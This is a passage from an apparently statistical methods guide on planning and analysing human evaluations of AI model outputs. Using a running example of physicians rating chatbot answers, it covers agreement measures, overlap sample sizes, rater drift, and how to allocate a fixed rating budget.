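2. Draw 60 questions at random from the list, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate kappa from the 120 answers belonging to the questions drawn.
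4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the kappas.

Resampling single answers would break up the pairs and bring the problem back, and this matters more when each question has more answers. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026), which studies whether chatbots comfort people when they should be helping them, up to 18 models answered each of 230 scenarios. To compare groups of models, the researchers used a statistical model that gives each scenario its own level of difficulty, and they checked the result with standard errors that allow for clustering.

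Resampling questions doesn't capture the uncertainty that comes from the choice of physicians. Six other physicians might agree more or less than these do, and six is too few to resample usefully. The interval therefore describes agreement within this panel and would be too narrow for physicians in general.

### The custom of double-rating 10% to 20%

Many researchers set the size of the overlap sample as a percentage of the items, often 10% to 20%. Much of the advice comes from content analysis. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, recommended at least 50 units or 10% of the full sample, and thought that more than 300 would rarely be necessary. Lovejoy, Watson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Reporting of Reliability in Published Content Analyses*, found that some textbooks suggested 10% to 25% and others 5% to 7%. They noted that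 people who give such advice offer little empirical justification for it.

The table shows what the percentages would mean for studies of different sizes if the physicians agreed as often as in the running example and all the answers were independent.

| Answers in the study | 10% double-rated | Margin for kappa | 20% double-rated | Margin for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | ±0.54 | 40 | ±0.38 |
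| 600 | 60 | ±0.31 | 120 | ±0.22 |
| 3,000 | 300 | ±0.14 | 600 | ±0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | ±0.08 | 2,000 | ±0.05 |

Double-rating 10% of the outputs is nearly useless in the small study, while double-rating 20% in the largest gives more precision than most developers need. Lacy and colleagues make the same objection using the example of a 7% rule, which gives 35 units out of 500 and 700 out of 10,000. They advise against using a percentage at all and ask researchers to report the number of double-rated units instead.

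Lombard and colleagues' rule is better because it includes counts, but its minimum of 50 would still leave a margin of ±0.34 in the running example. The margin would be about ±0.20 if the physicians accepted half the answers and still agreed on 85%. Lombard and colleagues also assume that the same coders code the whole reliability sample, and they reject giving coders different, partly overlapping sets, which is how the six physicians in the example work. Fifty shared answers would give each of the 15 pairs of physicians only three or four.

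### Calculating the number in advance

Statisticians and content analysts have published several methods for calculating the size of an overlap sample. These methods differ in what the researcher has to know or guess beforehand.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | Main assumptions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error formula for kappa | Expected agreement, chance agreement, margin | Two raters, independent items, not too few of them |
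| Rotondi and Donner's method, in the program kappaSize | Expected kappa, desired interval, frequency of each category, number of raters | At most five categories and six raters |
| Lacy and Riffe's formula (1996) | Number of items in the study, expected percent agreement, precision, confidence level | Unordered categories; it plans for percent agreement, not for kappa |
| Krippendorff's table | Lowest acceptable alpha, significance level, frequency of the rarest category, number of raters | It tests alpha against a minimum and doesn't set a margin |
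| Vanbelle and colleagues' method | Expected agreement, share of positive results, number of raters | All raters judge all items and give positive results equally often |

*CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, a test of orthodontic software, used the standard error formula. Expecting a kappa of about 0.35 on a three-category measure, the researchers calculated that 56 cases would give a margin of ±0.20. The study included all 59 suitable cases that existed, so they used the calculation to estimate precision, not to choose the sample size.

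Results from these methods depend heavily on how common each category is. The review *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives an example that requires 784 observations for an expected kappa of 0.70, two equally common outcomes and a precision of 0.05. The review defines precision as the width of the interval, but 784 is the number for 0.05 on either side. These assumptions imply 85% agreement. With the same agreement but as few rejections as in the running example, the same precision would take about 2,350 observations.

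Two medical studies show the same effect. Both used kappaSize to find the sample size that would give an interval of 0.2 on either side of kappa. *Interrater and intrarater agreement and reliability of ratings*, on the shape of an opening in the skull, assumed equally common categories and needed 35 images. *Inter-rater agreement of CDC criteria and ASEPSIS score*, on wound infections after caesarean sections, assumed that 90% of patients would have no infection and 1% would have a deep one. It needed 102 patients, even though it had three raters instead of two. The researchers used a method for kappa because they knew of none for Krippendorff's alpha, although Lovejoy and colleagues describe the table that Krippendorff published.

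Adding raters reduces the number of items needed but usually not the total number of ratings. In an example by Vanbelle and colleagues, researchers who expect 80% agreement and want a margin of five percentage points need 144 patients with three raters (432 ratings) or 95 patients with eight (760 ratings). The method assumes that every rater rates every item in the overlap sample, so it doesn't apply directly to physicians who work in changing pairs.

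Weighted kappa on an ordered scale rarely has a usable sample-size formula, so *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* recommends simulation. The researcher generates many datasets with the expected kappa and category frequencies, calculates the confidence interval for each, and increases the number of items per dataset until enough of the intervals are acceptably narrow.

Every method requires a guess about the results before the study begins, and a bad guess can leave the sample too small. Suppose the developer uses the running example's figures to plan for a kappa estimate within ±0.10, but the models have improved and 95% of their answers are now truly acceptable. If the physicians are as accurate as in the example, kappa would be about 0.31, and the developer would need over 1,000 double-rated answers instead of 587. A small pilot helps, as does planning for fewer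 bad answers than expected.

### Choosing the items

A margin of error is meaningful only if the items that got a second rating were chosen at random. Lovejoy and colleagues examined 581 content analyses published between 1985 and 2010. Of those that checked reliability, only 37% checked every item or a probability sample, in which each item has a known chance of selection. That share did not improve over the 26 years, although reporting of reliability coefficients improved.

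| How the developer picks the items | What the agreement figure describes |
|---|---|
| At random from all items | All the items, within the margin of error |
| At random within groups, such as easy and hard questions | Each group, and all the items after weighting |
| Only items that look difficult | Difficult items |
| Only practice items from training | The raters at the start, on the practice items |

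Simple random selection is the easiest method to defend, but it can include too few rare cases. Lovejoy and colleagues imagine a study of crime on television news whose reliability sample includes only one report of domestic terrorism, which isn't enough to show whether coders recognise terrorism reliably. Lacy and colleagues therefore recommend drawing additional items at random until every category appears in the reliability sample.

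Stratified sampling deals with this in advance by dividing the items into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number from each at random. In the running example, both answers to a chosen question get a second rating, so the two models are always equally represented. Suppose 240 of the 300 questions are routine and 60 are hard, and the developer draws 30 of each. The physicians agree on 90% of the answers to routine questions and 65% of the answers to hard ones. The plain average is 77.5%, which is too low because hard questions make up half the sample but only a fifth of the study. The developer therefore weights each question by the number of questions it represents, which is 240 / 30 = 8 for a routine question and 60 / 30 = 2 for a hard one. The weighted agreement is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 65% = 85%.

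The developer could also stratify by the first physician's verdict to get more second opinions on rejected answers. For example, if the first physicians accepted 500 of the 600 answers and rejected 100, the developer could draw 60 from each group.

| | Counts in the sample | Weight | Weighted counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 54 | 8.33 | 450 |
| First accepts, second rejects | 6 | 8.33 | 50 |
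| First rejects, second accepts | 24 | 1.67 | 40 |
| Both reject | 36 | 1.67 | 60 |
| Percent agreement | 75% | | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | | 0.48 |
| Agreement on unacceptable answers | 0.71 | | 0.57 |

The weights restore the figures of the running example. The developer has to weight the four counts before calculating kappa, because the first physician gave only one verdict within each group, which makes kappa 0 in both. With the same 120 second ratings, kappa's margin of error is about a sixth smaller than under simple random selection. The second physicians must not know how the developer picked the answers, or they would expect half of them to be bad.

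Getting a second rating only on rejected answers shows how many rejections a second physician would overturn, but it can't reveal any answers that the first physician wrongly accepted. In the running example, a second physician would reject about 50 of the 500 accepted answers. Picking items because they look difficult is a good way to find gaps in a rubric, but the agreement figure will usually be too low for the study as a whole. Weighting can't correct this if easy items had no chance of selection.

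Ariel and Laban provide a rare check on how well a stratified sample represents the full set. They rated all 4,134 answers in their study themselves. Two outside raters then scored 191 of them, five from each combination of subject area and scenario type. Readers can therefore compare Ariel and Laban's agreement with each other on those 191 answers with their agreement on the full set.

| Authors' agreement (weighted kappa) | 191 sampled answers | All 4,134 answers |
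|---|---|---|
| Does the answer advance the user's goal? | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Does it acknowledge obstacles? | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Does comfort take the place of help? | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The sample contained less than 5% of the answers. Its results came close on all three criteria but were too favourable on the last, which is the study's focus. Some of the gap may be due to chance, and some may come from taking equal numbers of answers from groups of different sizes without weighting them.

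### Practice items and drift

Agreement measured during training is flawed evidence about the main study, because raters have usually just discussed similar items and haven't yet spent weeks working alone. Lombard and colleagues recommend a pilot test on about 30 units and a separate formal check during the main coding, and they report the result of the second. But they allow researchers to add the pilot units to the formal sample if agreement on them was adequate. This is a mistake, because keeping pilot results only when they are good inflates the final agreement figure.

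A rater's standards can change over time, which researchers call drift. A physician may grow more lenient after reading 80 mediocre answers, or start skimming. If all the double-rated answers come from the first week, nobody would notice later drift. Lacy and colleagues recommend repeated checks in any long project. Based on their experience, they suggest a check after a month if people code only occasionally, and another round if daily coding lasts more than two months.

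If the rating in the running example takes six weeks, the developer could include ten of the 60 shared questions in each week's work and have both physicians rate them that week. One week's 20 answers are too few to conclude much from, but the developer can compare the first three weeks with the last three. A fall in percent agreement of about 13 points or more would be hard to explain by chance.

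Agreement between physicians does not reveal drift that they share. If all six become more lenient at the same rate, they will still agree while the scores rise. To catch this, the developer can slip some answers from the first week into the last and check whether each physician gives the same verdict as before. It also helps to have both models' answers to a question rated in the same week, so that drift affects both models equally.

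### Overlap samples in three counselling studies

Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, trained software to predict how experts would rate practice conversations between students and people playing patients or parents. The experts judged humans rather than models, but the work was divided in the usual way. The experts gave each conversation an overall mark, and each of the three collections had its own kind of overlap sample.

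Four experts split 53 conversations about vaccination, rating 13 or 14 each. On subsets that two experts rated, the intraclass correlation was between 0.77 and 0.85. On a calibration set of six conversations, five of them rated by all four experts, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.24. Pairs of experts gave the same mark 42% of the time and were within one point of each other 94% of the time.

Hallmen and André attribute the low alpha to restricted range, and the small distances between the marks support this explanation. But the calibration set yields only 31 pairs of marks from six conversations, so its alpha would be very uncertain even without the restricted range. It is therefore weak evidence against the higher figures, and it can't confirm them either. Readers would get very different impressions of these experts depending on which of the two results they saw.

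One expert rated all 57 conversations about tick bites, and a second rated 15% of them, following the custom of double-rating a set percentage. The intraclass correlation was 0.80, but 15% of 57 is only about nine conversations, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.37 to 0.95.

The 85 conversations between teachers and parents had the largest overlap, with all four experts rating 24 of them. The intraclass correlation for a single expert was 0.53, which is the most precise of the three results. It is also the least directly relevant, for two reasons. The experts rated those 24 conversations on a similar question about helpfulness, not on the overall mark that the software had to predict. The 24 were also the earliest conversations, from before the programme switched from a five-point scale to a four-point one.

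Hallmen and André use these figures to judge how well any software could do. They take the square root of the intraclass correlation as a rough upper reference for the correlation between a prediction and an expert's mark. For the tick-bite conversations, that reference is about 0.89, but the interval for nine conversations runs from 0.61 to 0.97. Their software reached 0.49, which could be far below that reference or fairly close to it.

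### How Mei and colleagues checked their own ratings

For the survey of 284 papers by Mei and colleagues, two lead authors and three student contributors split the work of answering 37 questions about each paper. The contributors trained for three weeks. They annotated ten papers independently, went through their differences with the leads one by one, and then annotated five more.

The team calculated agreement from those last five papers by comparing each contributor's answers with the answers the two leads had settled on together. On the 23 yes-or-no questions, average agreement was 81% and kappa was 0.51. On questions with several options and one correct choice, agreement was 69% and kappa was 0.52. A sample write-up later in the paper gives different figures for the yes-or-no questions, 73% and 0.54. After the training, everyone annotated separate batches.

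Five papers with 23 questions make 115 answers per contributor. If these answers were independent, kappa's margin of error for one contributor would be about ±0.18, but a paper that describes its evaluation badly can cause disagreement on many questions at once. Five papers are also very few to represent 284. The team reported agreement for whole groups of questions because figures for single questions would have been too unstable. Comparing contributors with the leads shows how well they had learned the leads' standard. Two contributors who each match that standard 81% of the time, with unrelated errors, would match each other only about 69% of the time.

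During the main work, one of the leads checked a random sample of 105 papers, 60% of those annotated by others. This sample was much larger and better chosen than the five training papers, and it covered the ratings that the survey used. If the lead had answered the questions for some of those papers without seeing the first annotator's answers, the team could have calculated agreement from those two sets of answers instead.

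## How does rater disagreement affect scores and model comparisons?

Agreement figures describe pairs of ratings, but the developer in the running example will publish an average, the share of each model's answers that the physicians accepted. More data reduces the uncertainty that random errors by the physicians add to this average, but if their errors lean in one direction, the average will be wrong and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

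### Three sources of error in an average

Suppose the physicians accept 82.5% of model A's 300 answers. A repeat of the study could give a different figure because the developer drew easier questions or hired stricter physicians. There is also leftover noise, which neither the answers nor the physicians' severity explains. If the raters share the work equally, the variance of the average is

variance of the mean = item variance / n + severity variance / R + leftover variance / (n × k),

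where n is the number of items, R the number of raters and k the number of ratings per item. The standard error is the square root of this variance.

A yes-or-no verdict with an acceptance rate of 82.5% has a variance of 0.825 × 0.175 = 0.144. With a reliability of 0.48, about 0.069 of this comes from differences between answers. If physicians' acceptance rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the severity variance is 0.0025, and leftover noise accounts for the remaining 0.073 or so. The table gives the standard error from each source, in percentage points.

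| Design for model A | Items | Physicians | Leftover noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers, one rating each, six physicians | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Twice as many answers | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Twice as many ratings per answer | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Twice as many physicians | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Differences in severity between physicians account for less than 2% of the variance of a single verdict, but they are the largest source of error in the average because their variance is divided by the six physicians, not the 300 questions. Even with unlimited questions, the standard error would not fall below two points. Second ratings from the same six physicians reduce only the residual noise.

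This kind of projection is called a D-study in generalizability theory. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot to find the sources of variance. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the theory, adds that the answer depends on whom the results are meant to represent. Both works deal with language models as raters, but the arithmetic is the same for people. If the developer cared only about these six physicians, not physicians in general, the severity term would drop out.

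### Comparing two models

When the same physicians rate both models' answers, a physician's severity cancels out of the comparison, but a preference for one model's style does not. A physician who prefers short answers will favour the terser model on question after question, and only adding more physicians can average this out.

Questions partly cancel too, because a hard question tends to hurt both models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore bases its sample-size formula on paired differences, in which the analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question. Suppose that physicians accept 82.5% of both models' answers, and that the verdicts on the two answers to a question have a correlation of 0.3. Leaving aside physicians' tastes, the standard error of the difference is

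√(2 × 0.144 × (1 − 0.3) / 300) = 2.6 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference in acceptance is about 2.6 points, but it would be 3.1 points if the two models had answered different questions. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 7.3 points. Detecting a five-point difference with the same probability would take about 630 questions.

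*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated human evaluations in which both the items and the raters varied. It concluded that common designs, such as three crowd workers and 100 items, have too little statistical power to compare models reliably under typical assumptions. The median study in the survey by Mei and colleagues is not much larger, with 3 raters and 170 items.

### How averaging raises reliability

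The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much more reliable an average of k ratings is than a single one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one rating.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, report reliability for both a single rater and the average of five. Six chatbots each answered 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease, and five clinicians independently rated all 252 answers after a training session and a practice round on other questions. For accuracy, rated on a five-point scale, the intraclass correlation was 0.647 for a single clinician. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 5 × 0.647 / (1 + 4 × 0.647) = 3.235 / 3.588 = 0.902 for the average of five. This matches the figure Yu and colleagues report, because both of their figures come from the same estimated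 variances.

| Reliability of | One rating | Average of 2 | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, kidney study | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Empathy, kidney study | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Verdicts in the running example | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Yu and colleagues scored each answer's accuracy by averaging five ratings, so 0.902 is the right reliability figure for their scores. They treated 0.75 or more as acceptable. The reliability of a single clinician's ratings would have been below 0.75 for both accuracy and empathy, so a hospital that repeated the study with one rater could not cite 0.902 as evidence for its own scores.

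The formula assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel of model judges with few effective votes, and the same can happen with people. If five clinicians' errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, averaging their scores would reduce error only about as much as averaging scores from 2.3 independent clinicians. The intraclass correlation wouldn't reveal this problem, because it counts errors that all the raters share as real differences between the answers.

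Reliable ratings also don't guarantee a precise score for each model. In Yu and colleagues' study of six chatbots, five clinicians agreed well on which answers were safe, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.854. By majority vote, safety rates ranged from 83% for Doubao (35 of 42 answers) to 93% for ChatGPT (39 of 42), but the differences among the chatbots were not statistically significant. With 42 questions, a safety rate of about 88% has a standard error of five percentage points, so a ten-point gap could easily be chance. Several hundred more questions would have reduced this uncertainty, while five more clinicians would hardly have affected it. Yu and colleagues chose the number of questions to cover the topic, not to reach a given statistical power, and they warn that the lack of a significant difference does not show that the chatbots are equally safe.

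### Errors that don't average out

Even unrelated mistakes can bias a score. Suppose the physicians accept 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and 85% of model A's answers and 75% of model B's are truly good.

1. The physicians accept 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 81% of model A's answers.
2. They accept 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 75% of model B's answers.

The measured gap is six points, although the true gap is ten. Model B's score is correct only because the physicians happen to reject as many good answers as they accept bad ones.

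The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Dorner and Hardt (2024) derive the same result in *Don't Label Twice* for raters who are equally accurate on both kinds of item. If such raters are right with probability q, the factor is 2q − 1. The physicians in earlier examples judge 92% of answers correctly, so their factor is 0.84, and a true ten-point gap would appear as 8.4 points.

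Adding questions would only make the developer more confident of the six-point gap. The smaller gap is also harder to detect, and would take nearly three times as many questions as one of ten points. If the developer knows how often physicians accept good and bad answers, the correction is simple:

true share of good answers = (observed share − 0.30) / 0.60.

For model A this gives (0.81 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 85%. But it multiplies the standard error by 1.67, and the developer can learn the two rates only by giving physicians some answers whose quality is already known.

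Shrinkage preserves the order of the models as long as the physicians make mistakes at the same rate for both. If model B wrote so persuasively that the physicians accepted 60% of its bad answers, they would accept 82.5% of its answers overall, and it would score above model A's 81% despite being ten points worse.

Agreement statistics are a poor measure of this kind of bias. The table shows two pairs of physicians who rate model A's answers with the error rates above. The physicians in one pair make unrelated mistakes, while those in the other make the same mistakes on the same answers, perhaps because they trained in the same place.

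| | Unrelated mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's score (truly 85%) | 81% | 81% |
| Percent agreement | 78% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Gap between models with one physician (truly 10 points) | 6 points | 6 points |
| Gap with a majority vote of three such physicians | 7.6 points | 6 points |

Bias is harder to remove from the pair with the perfect kappa. A majority vote among three physicians can correct some errors when their mistakes are unrelated, but it can't correct a mistake that all three make.

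### How should the developer spend 720 ratings?

The running example has a budget of 720 ratings. The developer could spend them on 720 different answers, on 360 answers with two ratings each, or on fewer answers with more ratings. If the answers are independent, the variance of the average is

p(1 − p) × [1 + (k − 1) × r] / N,

where p is the acceptance rate, N the total number of ratings, and r the reliability of one rating.

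| Answers | Ratings per answer | Standard error of the acceptance rate | Reliability of each answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 1 | 1.4 points | 0.48 |
| 360 | 2 | 1.7 points | 0.65 |
| 240 | 3 | 2.0 points | 0.73 |
| 120 | 6 | 2.6 points | 0.85 |

These standard errors leave out the choice of physicians, which affects all four designs about equally if the same six people do the work.

For a fixed number of ratings, rating each answer once gives the most precise average, because a second rating of the same answer partly repeats the first and so adds less information than a rating of a new answer. Double-rating half as many answers never lowers the standard error of the average, even when raters are unreliable. It raises the standard error by 22% at a reliability of 0.48 and by 5% at a reliability of 0.10.

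The actual design in the running example, with one rating for each of 480 answers and two for each of the other 120, gives a standard error of 1.5 points. The overlap sample therefore adds only about a tenth of a point to the standard error.

Several conditions can make more ratings per item the better choice. One is that new items are scarce or expensive. If obtaining one more answer costs as much as c ratings, the best number of ratings per answer is roughly

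k = √( c × (1 − r) / r ).

With a reliability of 0.48, two ratings per answer are better than one once c exceeds about 1.85. At four minutes per rating, this threshold equals the cost of about seven and a half minutes of a physician's time. Generating an answer with a language model costs far less, but writing a realistic case or getting permission to use a patient's record can cost much more. If only 80 cases of a rare disease exist, the developer will run out of cases while still able to collect more ratings.

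More ratings per item also make sense if the developer cares about individual answers, for example when deciding which ones to remove from a patient leaflet. The reliability column then matters more than the standard error. Riley and colleagues cite earlier translation research with non-expert crowd workers, which found that a score needed at least 15 ratings to correlate well with a score based on many more ratings.

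The developer may also want to know how widely opinions vary. If half of physicians would accept an answer and half would reject it, a single rating makes it look either acceptable or unacceptable. The developer needs many ratings of the same answer to tell a divisive answer from one that nearly everybody accepts.

### Why do published studies disagree?

Riley and colleagues used their translation ratings to compare simulated studies that had one rating per document with studies that had half as many documents and two ratings each. Single rating gave consistently more stable rankings in both language pairs. They drew new documents for each simulated study because they had only three ratings per item. Two double-rated studies of the same documents would have shared many ratings and looked more stable than they were.

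Riley and colleagues say that the answer depends on whether documents or raters vary more. By the formula above, that affects only the size of the advantage. If raters vary much more than documents do, single and double rating are nearly equal. They also list limits to their advice. Their raters were experienced professionals, they studied only the order of the systems and not their absolute quality, and they never had more than three ratings per item.

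Dorner and Hardt reached the same conclusion by proof. In their setting, a researcher picks the more accurate of two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories, by comparing their output with human labels. They proved that, with a large enough budget, one label per data point gives the best chance of choosing correctly. They believe this also holds for small budgets, and found no exception in a numerical search over more than four billion combinations of settings.

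An example with three labels per item helps show why. Taking a majority vote of three labels makes the measured gap between the classifiers at most 1.5 times as large as a single label does. Spreading those labels over three times as many items instead divides the standard error by √3, or about 1.73, which improves the comparison more. Dorner and Hardt name exceptions, including expensive data points and label errors that favour the worse classifier, as with the persuasive model B above.

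Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found the opposite for some measures. They studied questions such as how toxic a comment is, assuming no single right answer and treating the whole range of human responses as the truth. They simulated a model A whose responses followed the same distribution as people's, and a model B whose responses they distorted by a known amount. They looked for the mix of items and responses per item that most reliably detected the difference between the two models.

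The best number of responses per item depended on the measure. Mean absolute error is the average gap, across items, between a model's average response and the average human response. For this measure, a fixed budget was often more effective with as many as 100 responses per item. When an item has few human ratings, their average is so noisy that even a perfect model appears to make errors. With 1,000 items, the researchers needed at least 25 raters per item to get a significant result.

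For "wins", the number of items on which one model comes closer to the human average than the other, more items were better than more responses per item. Homan and colleagues explain that if model A's error on an item is 0.10 and model B's is 0.12, A still wins if its error rises to 0.11. More responses per item would make the two errors more precise but would seldom change the count.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to categorical responses. Two of its measures are accuracy, which checks whether a model's most common response matches the most common human response, and total variation, which compares the full distributions. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings at which the paper found a significant difference, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that total. I divided the first number by the second to get the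 approximate number of items.

| Human ratings of | Accuracy: total ratings | Per item | Items | Total variation: total ratings | Per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| Offensive language, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
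| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 5 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best in four of the five cases, which fits the results of Riley and colleagues and of Dorner and Hardt. For total variation, the best number was 40 to 240. Korn and Welty (2026) make the same distinction in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a general audience. They recommend more items if the goal is to match the majority and more raters if it is to capture the range of opinion. Their warning that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few mainly concerns the second goal.

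The very small numbers of items in the right-hand column call for caution. No developer should choose between two models based on eight comments, let alone one. So few are enough in the simulation because model B's responses are distorted on every item, so almost any item can reveal the difference. A real model may do well on most questions and fail badly on a few, such as those about drug interactions, and a handful of items would probably miss those failures.

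In the simulations, each model also produced as many responses per item as there were human ratings, so part of the benefit may come from sampling the models more often. The best number of ratings also depended on the statistic. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were equally good), one to eight ratings per item were best for total variation in these five cases. They have not tested their recommendations on newly collected data.

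| Study | Raters | Goal | Better use of a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | Professional translators | Rank translation systems by average score | One rating per item |
| Dorner and Hardt | Theoretical, with random errors | Find the more accurate of two classifiers | One rating per item |
| Homan and colleagues | Simulated from ratings of toxicity and offensiveness | Match the average human response | Many ratings per item |
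| Homan and colleagues | The same | Count the items on which each model is closer | More items |
| *Forest vs Tree* | Simulated from five sets of ratings | Match the most common response | Usually one or two ratings per item |
| *Forest vs Tree* | The same | Match the full range of responses | Many ratings per item |

Most of the conflict comes from differences in goals. The developer in the running example wants to compare two acceptance rates, so outside the overlap sample, the budget is better spent on more questions with one rating each. A developer studying whether answers seem empathetic to different kinds of patients might reasonably choose fewer questions with several ratings each.

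### Separate groups of raters

The simulations by Homan and colleagues and in *Forest vs Tree* treat every rating as coming from a new person. In practice, each rater judges many items with the same habits. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using data that record who gave each rating.

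In the data on toxic comments, the same small group of people rated all 20 comments in a batch. The researchers first resampled the ratings of each comment separately, ignoring that the same people had rated other comments. They then resampled whole batches together with their raters. The table shows the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant result.

| Measure | Ignoring the batches | Keeping the batches |
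|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, wins, recall, KL divergence | 500 | 2,500 |
| Mean absolute error, F1 score, Jensen–Shannon distance | 500 | 1,000 |

An analyst who ignored the batches would therefore think a study was large enough when it needed two to five times as many ratings. The best number of ratings per comment also rose from 9 to 20 for mean absolute error but stayed at one for accuracy. The effect extended beyond batches. In a set of 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 raters had judged, keeping track of the raters raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045 with 5,000 ratings.

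The six physicians in the running example also work in batches, since each is the first rater for a separate set of 50 questions. A test that treats the 600 answers as independent would overstate the evidence. Giving both models' answers to the same physician removes the part of this problem that comes from some physicians rating more harshly than others. The developer can use a mixed-effects model that includes effects for questions, physicians and each physician's preference between the two models, but six physicians are too few to estimate those preferences well.

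A much larger study suggests how much the number of raters can matter when judgements are a matter of taste. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected over 120,000 comparisons of synthetic speech in ten Indian languages from 1,915 listeners. They then checked how few listeners could give nearly the same ranking as the full data, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. They needed about 200 listeners for five systems and about 100 for seven.

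The correlation threshold probably explains why ranking more systems required fewer listeners. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of seven lowers the correlation to 0.96, which passes, while the same swap in a ranking of five lowers it to 0.90, which fails. With 200 listeners, ranking five or seven systems also required about 1,000 sentences. The ranking stabilised before the scores became precise, so Anand and colleagues advise caution about small differences between neighbouring systems.

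Physicians who share guidelines and a rubric should differ less than listeners choosing a pleasant voice, so the developer is unlikely to need 100 of them. But hiring twelve physicians to rate 25 questions each, instead of six to rate 50 each, would reduce the standard error of model A's score from 3.0 to 2.6 points with the same total number of ratings. The developer would need extra time to recruit and train six more people.

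## How closely do domain experts agree, and why do they differ?

The running example assumes that physicians' acceptance rates vary by about five percentage points and that a single verdict has a reliability of 0.48. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI published for testing language models, provides data for checking both numbers. Physicians read a model's response and marked whether it met a written criterion, such as one about emergency referrals.

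Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each made up of one response and one criterion, and 94.1% of the cases had exactly two raters. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Two physicians who each passed 77% of cases at random would disagree on about 35% of them. The actual disagreement rate implies a chance-corrected agreement of just under 0.4, somewhat worse than in the running example. The comparison is reasonably fair because both sets of verdicts are yes-or-no and mostly positive.

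### Where the variation comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a mixed model in which each verdict (1 for met, 0 for not met) is the sum of an overall average, a physician effect, a criterion effect and a remainder.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

A physician variance of 0.0043 means that physicians' pass rates have a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, slightly more than in the running example. Differences of that size explain few individual splits. When the researchers removed the verdicts of seven outlying physicians, the split rate fell by only 0.06 points. But differences in severity can still be the largest source of error in a model's average score if only six physicians rate its outputs.

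The criterion's share of the variation in verdicts mostly reflects differences in how hard the criteria are to meet, which isn't disagreement. When the researchers modelled disagreements between experts instead of verdicts, the criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation.

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remainder as noise from individual physicians' reactions to specific cases and from each physician's own inconsistency. This interpretation is too broad, because their model has no term for the case. If one response plainly meets a criterion and another fails it, physicians will agree on both, but the difference between the two responses will still be counted in the remainder.

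The split rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the remaining variance is disagreement. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance between two raters of the same case is half the split rate, or about 0.11 here. That is 62% of the total variance, and differences in the physicians' severity account for 2.4 of those 62 percentage points.

| Part of the variation | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Differences between criteria | 16% |
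| Differences between cases that both physicians recognise | 22% |
| Physicians' general severity | 2% |
| All other disagreement | 60% |

The last row is still large, and one verdict from each of two physicians isn't enough to break it down further. A physician may always object to a certain kind of advice, or may have misread the response that day. Telling these apart would require the same physician to judge the same case twice, which nobody in the dataset did. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of a borderline breast biopsy only 53% of the time. They suggest such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder, but they have no data to test this.

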